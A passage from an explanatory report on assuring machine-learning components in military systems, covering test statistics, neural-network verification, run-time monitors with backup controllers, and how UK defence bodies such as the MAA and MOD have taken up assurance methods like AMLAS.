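Recording more video on the same flights would hardly help. At this correlation, one flight gives at most as much evidence as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent frames, however long the recording, so 30 flights give at most as much as 100. To match 2,995 independent trials, the team would need about 920 flights of 100 frames each. A buyer who reads that a supplier tested on a million images should ask how many flights, places and vehicles the images came from.

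### Proofs about a learned component

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has a property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. Take a picture x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c, and choose a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every picture x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network scores class c higher than every other class.

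Researchers often set ε to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even then, a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels has around 10^3,870 permitted variations, far too many to test.

Most leading tools pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2a − b, and the permitted changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool repeats this layer by layer. If the correct class still scores highest for every value in the final ranges, the tool has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. The ranges are often too wide to prove this, because the tool treats values that rise and fall together as though they varied separately. It then splits the problem, for example into one case where a neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and tries again. The number of cases can double with each split,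 so the tool runs out of time on hard problems. Most tools also search directly for a counterexample, a permitted picture that changes the answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a common set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results varied a good deal between networks.

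| Network | Size | Result for the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Settled all 186 problems |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | Proved 18 of 18 |
| Object detector (cut-down YOLOv2) | Pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | Proved 66 of 72 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Proved 123 of 200 |

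Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to what a tool can handle. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems involve changing only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, with only two or three layers, yet the winning tool failed to solve 77 of their cases. Their structure is harder to bound, and the team that built the winning tool had proposed these problems and removed the easy cases. The object detector is the network closest to the drone's, though a high-definition video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels as its input.

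Formal verification works best on the aircraft networks. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write requirements about whole flight situations, and several tools can now determine whether the networks meet them, taking no more than about two minutes for each requirement. Engineers cannot write such requirements for pictures of tanks, so researchers instead check small changes to known pictures, because they can define that set.

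This leaves out most of what happens in the field. Rain, a camouflage net or a different viewing angle alters many pixels by far more than 1/255. Some researchers define changes in physical terms instead, but they can handle only small ranges. One set of problems in the competition covers indoor camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Each proof also applies to only one picture. Developers can report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures on which the network is both correct and provably robust, but this is still a statistic from a sample, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary test score if the sample is mostly desert.

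Making a network easier to prove things about can also make it less accurate. The competition included image classifiers that developers had trained to be provably robust. One classified 83.5 per cent of a set of small pictures in ten classes correctly, and was provably robust on 66.0 per cent, for changes in brightness of up to 2/255. When the developers trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. An army would probably not accept that loss for protection against such small changes.

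The tools make mistakes. The organisers marked at least one answer wrong for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which had one error. These errors include missing or invalid counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. But Ladner and colleagues warn that those problems contain almost no known counterexamples, so they would not reveal a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. A safety case that relies on a proof should therefore identify the tool and the hardware, and ideally include a second tool's result.

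### Cheaper proofs for the software around it

A learned component is usually a small part of a weapon's software. Conventional code reads the camera, decodes pictures, handles the radio link and enforces the boundary of the operating area. Experts have long been able to formally verify such code, but the work took years, so few projects attempted it.

AI has reduced the work needed to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs exit normally,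 without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

For the drone, a proof like this could show that no malformed picture or radio message crashes the software, which would also close off one route for a cyberattack. It would do much less for the detector, because "recognises a tank" has no exact definition to prove, as "never crashes" does. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply that definition. Even if the code that runs the network has no errors, the network can still classify an ambulance as a tank.

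AI can speed up the building of verification tools for neural networks as well. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, came from a two-person team that had Claude write the code over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. But it checks the same narrow properties as its rivals.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can limit the damage a learned component can do, even if nobody can prove that it always behaves well. In a design called Simplex, the learned component controls the system only while certain conditions hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the conditions, a simpler, verified backup controller, and a switching rule that determines when the backup takes over. Engineers can make the backup simple enough to verify because it only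 has to keep the system safe, not perform the mission.

A safety case needs different evidence about each part. The monitor has to measure the quantity that matters quickly and reliably. The switching rule has to act early enough, because a drone that starts to turn at the edge of its permitted area will leave it before completing the turn. Engineers therefore need to show that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state in which the rule might activate it. They also need to show that whatever disabled the learned component cannot disable the backup too.

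Independence also affects the estimated rate of undetected errors. Suppose a component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. Multiplying gives one undetected error in 100,000 uses, but this holds only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the component does. If both depend on the same camera, fog may cause both to fail at once, and the real rate could be close to one in 1,000.

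### A flight test on a modified F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of one such system, Guardrails, on the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology of this kind. The aircraft made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. A human pilot flew it and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

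Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre at that moment, a level turn through 180 degrees. From the predicted path it calculates a safety margin, h, which reaches zero when the backup can only just keep the aircraft within its limits. Instead of switching abruptly, it blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

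The constant β sets how close to the limit the system steps in. The value of λ rises from nearly zero far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, to one at a margin of zero, where the backup has full control. In one test, the system had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against both limits and the aircraft stayed within them, though it bobbed up and down near the limits as control passed back and forth.

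Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Engineers can add a margin to cover such errors, but they have to measure them first, which they do with flights like these.

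Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence. By the formula for clean runs, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 19 per cent, and that assumes the situations were a random sample of flying, when they came from a test plan. The case for Guardrails rests mainly on the proof, and the flights serve as a check that the model is close enough to the aircraft.

The flights also don't show how well the system would restrain a learned pilot, which may give more unusual commands than a human one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system with a neural network flying the X-62A, but only in simulation. Learned agents have flown the real aircraft, including in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, under a programme with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. An older system of "safety trips" monitored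 more than 200 limits on the aircraft, according to The Air Current. Edwards Air Force Base says safety pilots on board could disengage the AI and never had to use the safety switch. Officials withheld details such as the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds, Breaking Defense reported, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the agents pushed against the limits. A programme official quoted by ADBR acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which is a reason to be careful with evidence from simulation alone.

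A monitor can check altitude, position and g-force because instruments can measure them. A monitor on the drone could likewise keep it inside its operating area and stop the detector from proposing vehicles when the light is too poor. It could not check whether a particular proposal is wrong, because it would have to recognise tanks better than the detector does. Some weapons also lack a safe fallback. A jet can turn away and fly level, and a surveillance drone can stop making proposals, but a munition in its last seconds of flight may have no harmless place to divert to.

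### The methods compared

Because their weaknesses differ, the methods can support one another. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion runs. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove the program correct for all but a thousandth of its expected use, they need only about three million failure-free runs within the unproved part. This calculation still depends on knowing how often each kind of input occurs.

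| Method | Claim it can support | Assumption it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | The failure rate is below a stated limit, with 95% confidence | Trials are independent and match the conditions of use | Most test pictures show desert, or come from a few flights, and the fighting is in forest |
| Formal verification of a learned component | No change within a defined range alters the answer for the chosen pictures | The range covers the changes that occur in use, and the tool and hardware match the mathematics | Rain or a net changes the picture by more than the range allows |
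| Formal verification of conventional code | The program always obeys a written rule, such as never crashing | The rule captures what users need, and the model of the computer is accurate | The code works perfectly and passes on a wrong identification |
| Run-time monitor with a backup controller | The system stays within measurable limits even if the learned component errs | The monitor detects the danger in time, and the backup works from that point | Fog blinds monitor and component together, or the error breaks no limit that the monitor measures |

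## By what routes does research reach a defence ministry?

A method for testing, proving or monitoring a learned component affects what a ministry buys only once officials take it up. Uptake can range from inclusion on a reading list to use in helping decide whether an aircraft flies, so it helps to divide it into four degrees.

| Degree | What officials do | Example for the imaginary drone |
|---|---|---|
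| Mentioned | Name the method in an official document | A guide includes AMLAS under further reading |
| Recommended | Suggest that readers use or consider it | A regulator offers AMLAS as a way to assure the detector |
| Required | Oblige the supplier to use it, through a rule or a contract | The contract demands a completed AMLAS safety case |
| Checked before a decision | Examine the result when they could still refuse or delay | An official reads the case and can hold up acceptance |

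The degrees need not come in order. A supplier may write an AMLAS safety case that the contract didn't require, and an official may read it closely before accepting the drone. Or the contract may require a safety case, which the supplier delivers but no official reads.

It is realistic to worry that safety cases go unopened. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), by the Defence Safety Authority, the MOD's independent safety regulator, finds that failures come mostly from poor implementation of existing policies, not from gaps in them. It also criticises defence organisations for relying on governance activity as a sign that they control their risks. The regulator saw little collective action by the MOD's senior safety committee after the previous year's report. The 2026 report concerns safety in general, not AI, and its clearest examples come from the land forces, but it is still a good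 reason not to assume that people use a method because it is required.

### Defence laboratories and research agencies

Some researchers already work for the ministry. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) set out what assurance should achieve at each stage of machine learning development, surveyed the methods available, and identified the problems that remained open. Ashmore worked at Dstl, and Calinescu and Paterson worked at York, where Paterson also helped to write AMLAS.

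Two years later, Dstl's short guide for non-specialists borrowed the survey's way of sorting the inputs that a learned component might receive. For the drone's detector, the input domain is everything the software will accept, including pictures of pure static. The operational domain is the set of inputs the detector should expect in use. It includes a failure domain, such as pictures from a cracked lens, and an adversarial domain, such as pictures of a vehicle that the enemy has painted to fool the detector. A supplier who tests only on clean footage of unaltered vehicles has not covered the failure or adversarial domain, however many pictures the test includes.

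The guide conveys the idea well but leaves out most of the survey. It is one of Dstl's "Biscuit Books", a series for readers to dip into over tea, and has no room for individual methods or their weaknesses. AMLAS, then less than a year old, appears only as a link under further reading, so it counts as a mention. Dstl also explains in the guide that AI still lacked the recognised good practice on which traditional assurance relies, so developers had to argue each case separately. Requiring a particular method at that point would have been odd.

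Defence research agencies can also pay outside teams to build tools. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Assured Autonomy programme in about 2018 to fund university work on verifying learned controllers. Vanderbilt University released one of the resulting tools, NNV, as open-source software. Anyone can use such a tool, but programme offices are not required to, and procurement records don't show who has downloaded it. DARPA's work on the X-62A test aircraft produced flying experience rather than a published method.

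### From York to the aviation regulator

AMLAS's path into British military aviation is easier to follow because most of the documents that record it are public. York's work had charitable as well as defence funding. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* puts the charity's grant for York's programme at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. York released AMLAS in February 2021, and Dstl mentioned it later that year.

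Three years after AMLAS was released, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), a two-page notice, still named no method for assuring machine learning. In it, the regulator complains that technology has moved too fast for aviation to have the specific standards it needs, and tells developers to keep using the existing safety frameworks in the meantime. The notice's replacement, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), appeared on 10 October and names AMLAS.

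| | Notice of February 2024 | Notice of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety-critical systems that directly influence flight path, propulsion or safety features | Safety-related systems that influence them, with separate advice on certified aircraft, non-certified drones and air traffic equipment |
| Main difficulty with AI | It is "inherently non-deterministic", and standards are lacking | Low-level requirements and their verification differ from those of ordinary software |
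| Guidance on machine learning | None named | AMLAS, European civil aviation guidance, objectives from a safety engineers' club, and an unfinished industry standard |
| Design advice | Show reliability and robustness, including fail-safe modes | Use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined operational design domain, and limit them with conventional monitors |
| Evidence | Rigorous trials, testing and evaluation | Trials, testing and analysis, with monitoring in service for evidence that the system is unsafe |
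| Next step | Standards "in due course" | More guidance "as needed" |

The 2025 notice diagnoses the problem better than the 2024 description, which did not fit the many trained classifiers that are deterministic. It identifies the broken link between requirements and code, which Dstl had already described in 2021. As a result, the MAA now warns that nobody can test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions, and that such testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance", meaning evidence about how the developers built the component. AMLAS is a method for producing that kind of evidence.

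A developer who wants to put AI in a certified aircraft should raise a Military Certification Review Item that proposes an approach to assurance for the MAA to agree. The notice lists AMLAS among guidance "available for consideration" when preparing this item, but the developer is free to propose something else. AMLAS is therefore recommended only weakly, since the MAA uses the word "recommended" for fixed models and careful explanation of requirements but offers AMLAS more tentatively.

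The notice does not have the force of a rule either. On its web page *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), which it still updates, the MAA says that such notices are administrative and "do not constitute Regulatory requirements". A review item could give AMLAS more force on a particular aircraft. If a developer proposed AMLAS and the MAA agreed, the MAA could judge the evidence against it, and the method could reach the fourth degree without becoming a general requirement. The notice gives no example of this.

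The notice describes AMLAS in a single sentence, as a set of safety case patterns and processes. It doesn't mention the six stages, a version number or how much evidence is enough. It also omits SACE, York's companion method for whole systems. Military aircraft already need a safety case for the whole system, which makes this omission less important, but a team that followed only the notice would have to work out for itself how that case fits together with the one for the machine learning component.

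Some of York's ideas may have reached the MAA without being credited to York. The MAA asks developers to explain how several kinds of work together show that a system meets the intent of its high-level requirements. It lists analysing hazards, setting performance and data requirements, choosing how the model learns, and verifying and validating the result, an order that closely follows the stages of AMLAS. The resemblance suggests York's influence but is weak evidence for it, because the MAA cites the MOD's own directive on dependable AI for this passage, and anyone who builds a learned component has to do these things in roughly this order.

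AMLAS is unlikely to become compulsory in military aviation soon. The Military Aviation Authority (2026) plans more guidance on AI and autonomy in its programme of work for the year to March 2027, and expects this guidance to be advisory, in line with civil regulators' approach.

### Standards committees

A recommendation in a notice can go out of date quickly. The 2025 notice refers readers to Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). By September 2026, EASA (2026) was presenting a proposed Issue 3 to aviation authorities, together with a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness. Standards committees change their documents more slowly, so regulators can build on them for longer.

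Two industry groups, working group 114 of the European body EUROCAE and committee G-34 of the American body SAE, do the most important committee work for military aircraft. In October 2025, they were still jointly writing a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. The MAA listed the unfinished standard alongside AMLAS.

Once complete, the standard could have far more influence than a university's guidance. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) already includes DO-178C, the industry standard for conventional aircraft software, among its assurance frameworks, and EUROCAE publishes the same standard under its own number. If the MAA treated the new standard in the same way, developers would have a recognised process to follow and would need a good reason to depart from it. However, a committee of manufacturers and regulators first has to turn the research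 into wording that all of them can apply, and it would probably drop methods that only a few companies can use.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a network of safety engineers, works more informally. Its working group on autonomous systems has published general assurance objectives, including some for learned components. Dstl listed these beside AMLAS in 2021, as did the MAA in 2025. Over those four years, both the objectives and AMLAS went from being mentioned to being recommended. This suggests that neither a university's prestige nor an industry group's backing made much difference to how long this took.

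### Suppliers

A company can adopt a method without waiting for officials. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a conference talk given in April, covered naval cameras and similar sensors. Murali is a product safety engineer at Thales UK, which supplies such equipment to navies. According to the talk's outline, the framework aligns with AMLAS and requires stricter assurance as a system becomes more autonomous, for example when people supervise it instead of approving each action.

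The framework also adds techniques from elsewhere. One is STPA, a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. Another is SOTIF, a car industry approach to finding hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as a ship's camera mistaking a fishing boat for an attack craft in low sun. Health monitoring, watchdogs and fault-tolerant design provide protection during use.

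The talk is good evidence that a defence supplier takes AMLAS seriously, but not of official uptake, because the outline names no ship, contract or MOD decision. The method may still change more equipment through suppliers than by any other route. They do the development work that AMLAS describes, and a team that has built one safety case this way can reuse much of it for the next customer. A buyer would need to read the safety case itself, since "aligned with AMLAS" could mean that the supplier followed all six stages or only used their headings.

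### A research institute's framework for bought-in AI

AMLAS assumes that the people writing the safety case can see how the component was made, but a ministry that buys a finished product often can't. Powell and Oswald (2024) studied this problem in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They concluded that customers know less than suppliers, that suppliers have weak incentives to be open, and that nobody is sure who should carry out which checks.

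Their answer has four parts. The main part is a system card, a template that supplier and customer ideally fill in together and that then serves as the assurance case. It covers the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and what has to be repeated as the system changes. The second part is guidance on what counts as good enough evidence for each entry. The government also has to train people to review the cards, and it has to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose the information needed for them.

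Suppose the company that sells the drone's detector built it on a network that another firm had trained. AMLAS would call for data requirements and a development log, but the seller may have neither for the original training. The system card's supply chain section would show this gap, and the customer could then ask for the missing information, test the detector more thoroughly or decline to buy it. Interviewees told Powell and Oswald that the origin of data was the biggest issue with third-party AI. If the customer has no relationship with the supplier, it has to collect all the evidence itself.

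Powell and Oswald illustrate the framework with hypothetical cases and ask agencies and suppliers to try it on real ones. The British government has since included it in an online portfolio of assurance techniques. The entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, is written in the institute's voice ("we provide", "we recommend"), so the government is hosting a description, not endorsing the method. The entry acknowledges that the framework needs staff with several kinds of expertise and that suppliers may be reluctant to share information.

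A listing of this kind is a mention that helps officials find the method, but a trial by an agency would be much more informative, especially if a supplier refused to fill in part of the card. A later paper from the same institute, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), still found limits on both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

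### Advisers and Parliament

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up an ethics advisory panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The MOD's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) describes the panel as instrumental in developing the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which were published in June 2022. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) expects developers of important aircraft systems to consider these principles, according to its 2025 notice. It interprets the reliability principle as requiring clear performance targets, and developers must show that they meet these targets with a level of confidence that matches the risk.

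This is a fairly complete path from advice to a regulator's guidance, but it could carry little technical content. A principle of reliability requires the drone's developers to have a target for wrong proposals, but doesn't require them to count errors per vehicle instead of per frame. The panel also meets rarely. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, and that the chair emphasised the value of academic advice to the panel.

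The US Air Force asked the National Academies for a technical study of how it tests AI, which they published in 2023. A study like this can recommend specific changes to test organisations, and it begins with a military body that wants the findings, though that body doesn't have to act on them.

Parliament can at least get a public answer from the government. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023, and within three months the government had replied to all 36 of its conclusions and recommendations, several of which concern assurance.

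| Lords' recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Develop standards for testing, verifying and validating autonomous weapons, covering data, interaction with people, transparency and resilience | Agrees that testing must be rigorous; will review its policies, processes and standards and update them where necessary |
| Audit data sets continuously, with independent certification where appropriate | Describes data sharing with allies and tools for specialists to assure data sets; does not commit to independent certification |
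| Create an independent committee to overhaul the buying of AI, including clear criteria and regular audits after deployment | Will "examine options" for outside expertise, possibly including an independent body |
| Define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refuses |
| Publish the ethics panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes | Will publish the terms of reference, the membership and the minutes of past meetings |

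The reply about standards is the most relevant to assurance research, but it is one of the vaguest and names no published method. In it, the government also assures the committee that the MOD "already has robust and effective processes and procedures" for new capabilities. In the same month, the MAA was telling aircraft developers that the standards they needed for AI did not exist. The two statements are compatible, because existing processes can still stop an unsafe aircraft when no AI standard is available, but the reply does not show how large the gap in standards was.

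The clearest result is that minutes of the ethics panel are now public, including those from December 2025. The government had said that work on transparency was already under way, so the change cannot be attributed entirely to the Lords.

Researchers also submit evidence directly to Parliament. In *Written Evidence* to an earlier inquiry into defence procurement, researchers from Cambridge warned against buying machine-learning systems before they were safe. They asked for better assessment of systemic risk, flexible procurement standards, senior officials who would answer for errors in the procurement chain, and a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The last request failed when the government refused to adopt a definition in 2024. The MOD has since told its major organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, which appears to partly meet the request about accountability.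 However, many others were also asking for clearer accountability, and no document links the appointments to the Cambridge evidence.

### Training and people

Research can also reach officials through educational material. King's College London and Dstl have produced knowledge cards on military AI, and the accompanying website has a *Supporting Resources* page that lists three documents, all from the MOD: the directive on dependable AI, its toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and the 2022 policy that contains the ethical principles. An officer who read them would learn what the ministry expects, but would need to look elsewhere for research on how to meet those expectations.

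Other officials do the research themselves. Spayne, a Royal Navy warrant officer, was studying the assurance of lethal autonomous weapons for a doctorate at Cranfield University when he and three academics wrote *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024). An official who does this can bring back a more detailed understanding of a method, including why it sometimes fails, than a two-page notice can convey. The ministry may lose that knowledge when the official changes jobs.

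The MOD is paying for more such links. The Pathfinder International's *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence* reported in February 2026 that Dstl and a public research funder were jointly supporting AI projects and doctoral training. In July, the University of York (2026) announced that it had joined 34 other universities in the MOD's new Defence Universities Alliance, and named the assurance of autonomous systems among its strengths. These programmes address a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff, which the Defence Safety Authority considers the most significant constraint on improving safety in defence. If the MOD required a safety case for every learned component, it could have too few people able to judge them.

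### Speed, loss and proof

| Route | Time taken | Lost on the way | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence laboratory (survey to short guide) | About two years | Individual methods and their weaknesses | A citation and a reading list |
| Research agency (DARPA's verification tools) | No date of official adoption | Little, since the code is public | None without records of use in a project |
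| Regulator (AMLAS to the 2025 notice) | Four years and eight months | Stages, patterns and amounts of evidence | The notice, or better, an agreed review item |
| Standards committee (EUROCAE and SAE) | Unfinished in October 2025 | Probably whatever members cannot agree on | A regulator's adoption of the finished standard |
| Supplier (AMLAS to the Thales talk) | About five years until the talk | Unclear, since the safety case is private | The safety case and the buyer's review of it |
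| Research institute (Turing framework) | No official trial reported | Little, since the full report is public | A portfolio entry |
| Ethics panel (advice to principles) | About a year | Nearly all technical detail | The government's account, and minutes |
| Parliament (Lords' report to reply) | Under three months | Names of methods and technical detail | The reply, and what the government later publishes |
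| Training (cards and doctorates) | Years for a doctorate | Little for the person, much when that person leaves | Course records, which show attendance and not use |

The times are not strictly comparable, because a parliamentary reply achieves much less than a certification standard, but they do show a trade-off between speed and effect. Parliament got its answer quickly because the government could reply without changing how it tests anything. A standard takes years because companies will have to spend money to follow it, so they argue about the wording beforehand.

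Public documents are good evidence of the first three degrees of uptake, because anyone can look up whether a guide mentions AMLAS or a rule requires it. Evidence of the fourth is usually in safety cases, review items and acceptance decisions, which ministries and suppliers keep private for commercial or security reasons. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that nobody checks. The MAA could show whether checks happen on its own route, without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing how many review items for AI it has agreed, how many of them used AMLAS, and how often it sent a developer back for better evidence.

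## What has the British Ministry of Defence adopted?

The MOD has turned a good deal of assurance research into rules for its staff, mostly without naming the research. The main rulebook is its directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Part 1, dated November 2024, sets out what staff must do. Part 2 is supposed to help them do it, but its drafts have mostly stayed inside the ministry.

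### Who has to follow JSP 936

The MOD requires all its staff to apply the directive throughout a system's life, from early research to disposal. The directive covers software that identifies objects in surveillance footage, as well as language models that help with personnel work. It excludes predictive text on phones, and ordinary office AI assistants if little depends on what they write. It clearly covers the imaginary drone, with its detector of armoured vehicles.

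In the directive, the MOD uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice. A team that cannot meet a requirement, even a compulsory one, may "tailor" the directive, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. AI that was already in service has to comply only as far as possible. In the cover note, the MOD calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

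Every use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, on five levels from minor to critical, which determines who has to approve it. The organisation running the project handles minor and moderate risks, while critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. That makes sense once someone has tested the safeguards, but early in a project it can hide a bad assumption. The drone's engineers expected operators to reject nine out of ten wrong proposals. If the team rates the risk on that basis, the decision may stay in-house, where the senior officials who might have questioned the figure won't see it.

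### What evidence the MOD demands

The directive covers the whole path from requirements to use. The table lists its main demands on evidence.

| Subject | Compulsory ("must") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Analyse hazards that the AI introduces; set performance targets; describe the operating context and the distribution of the data | Cover faults in the data in the hazard analysis; explain how the team will demonstrate each requirement |
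| Data | Produce separate training, test and verification sets; record where the data came from | Make the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate; collect verification data separately where possible |
| Verification and validation | Demonstrate behaviour across the operational design domain, including its edges, and safe behaviour outside it | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient |
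| Suppliers | Make them demonstrate their competence, and argue why third-party software does not undermine confidence | Consider contract terms on access to data, algorithms and models |
| Use and change | Monitor performance and surroundings; test old and new behaviour after an update; demonstrate performance again after a substantial change to the host system | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions |

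Some of these demands address known weaknesses in testing. The MOD requires teams to describe the distribution of their data, which makes it harder for a supplier to test mostly over desert and let readers assume the tests covered other terrain. For civilian products, teams must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions a product was designed for and those of military use. For example, nobody may ever have tried to fool a detector from a civilian delivery drone, so the team has to test how far its performance drops when someone does.

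The division between "must" and "should" is less convincing for verification. A team must test across the whole operational design domain, but the MOD only recommends evidence that the tests were enough, which is often the weakest part of an assurance case. The rules are stricter for safety-related systems, whose AI risks must go into the wider safety case and whose suppliers must provide evidence for the safety argument. The drone would need such a case, but a planning tool that nobody classed as safety-related could meet the compulsory requirements with test results and little explanation of why they matter.

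The MOD deliberately provides no scale of dependability. It leaves the amount of evidence to judgement, asking for confidence "commensurate" with users' reliance on the system. The drone team could rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 299 trials without a failure, or of 0.1 per cent with 2,995, and the directive does not specify which is enough. A single threshold would not suit rules that cover both personnel software and weapons. But without any thresholds, a supplier and a programme office can read the same requirement and disagree in good faith about whether the supplier has met it.

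Where AI replaces people or an older system, the MOD allows the team to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This argument is easy to understand, but the team has to know how often the people made mistakes. For the drone, that would require a trial in which analysts look for armour in the same footage without the detector's help.

### Research with and without credit

The directive cites only one academic paper, the survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, as the source of the four properties that data should have. Stage three of AMLAS uses the same four properties. Nine of the 13 entries in the directive's reference list are the MOD's own publications. The directive does not mention AMLAS, although Dstl pointed readers to it in 2021 and the aviation regulator did so in 2025.

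Several of the MOD's compulsory demands still closely match published methods. The MOD requires a separate team to verify the model on the team's own data, as in stage five of AMLAS. Teams must show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement, which is the difficult translation in stage two of AMLAS. They must also limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function, which engineers often do with a run-time monitor.

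The missing names matter more to users than to the uncredited researchers, because a team that has to show that its data meet the intent of a requirement isn't pointed to a method for doing so. The MOD says it would be inappropriate to prescribe solutions across such varied technologies, and instead requires developers to review the latest "government and commercial standards and guidance". Read strictly, that phrase excludes guidance from universities. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also works through the directive's requirements, to examine the practical challenges of applying it.

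### Part 2 and the Practitioner's Handbook

The MOD planned to write the guidance in Part 2 during 2024. In the meantime it gave staff early drafts: guidance on the role of the senior officers, a template for describing a model, a framework for managing ethical risk, assurance questions, and case studies. Part 2 also includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which is not public. A supplier could therefore read in Part 1 that its evidence had to be adequate without seeing the questions MOD staff would use to judge it.

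In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the MOD's technical hub for AI, published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which makes more of this guidance available to industry. Whittaker summarises the handbook for the law firm Burges Salmon in *AI and Defence*. The handbook follows the life cycle of a system and includes templates, checklists and a map showing the recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and the people to whom a team should escalate a problem. It treats assurance as a cycle that continues after deployment. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

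The handbook's main tools are model cards, system cards and data cards. A model card is a short document that records what a model is for, how well it performs, and its risks and limitations. For the drone's detector, it might show a miss rate of 1 per cent in desert and 20 per cent in forest. A system card describes the wider system and its surroundings, so it would record that operators review each proposal and how often they reject wrong ones. A buyer who received only the model card could miss the weakest assumption in the drone's safety case.

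The system card resembles the one in Powell and Oswald's framework for national security, which CETaS, the Turing Institute's centre for security research, also set out in a policy brief (CETaS, 2024). Powell and Oswald called for templates, guidance on evidence, trained reviewers and contract clauses. The handbook provides the templates and some of the guidance, but it can't provide the reviewers or the clauses.

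According to CSIS, the Defence AI Centre's wider assurance framework includes a model card that teams across British defence now use and a risk assessment process based on the directive's five levels. A completed card does not establish whether the evidence is good enough. CSIS recommends that the centre publish the minimum assurance needed at each level so that companies and outside assessors know what to aim for.

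### The gap between rhetoric and practice

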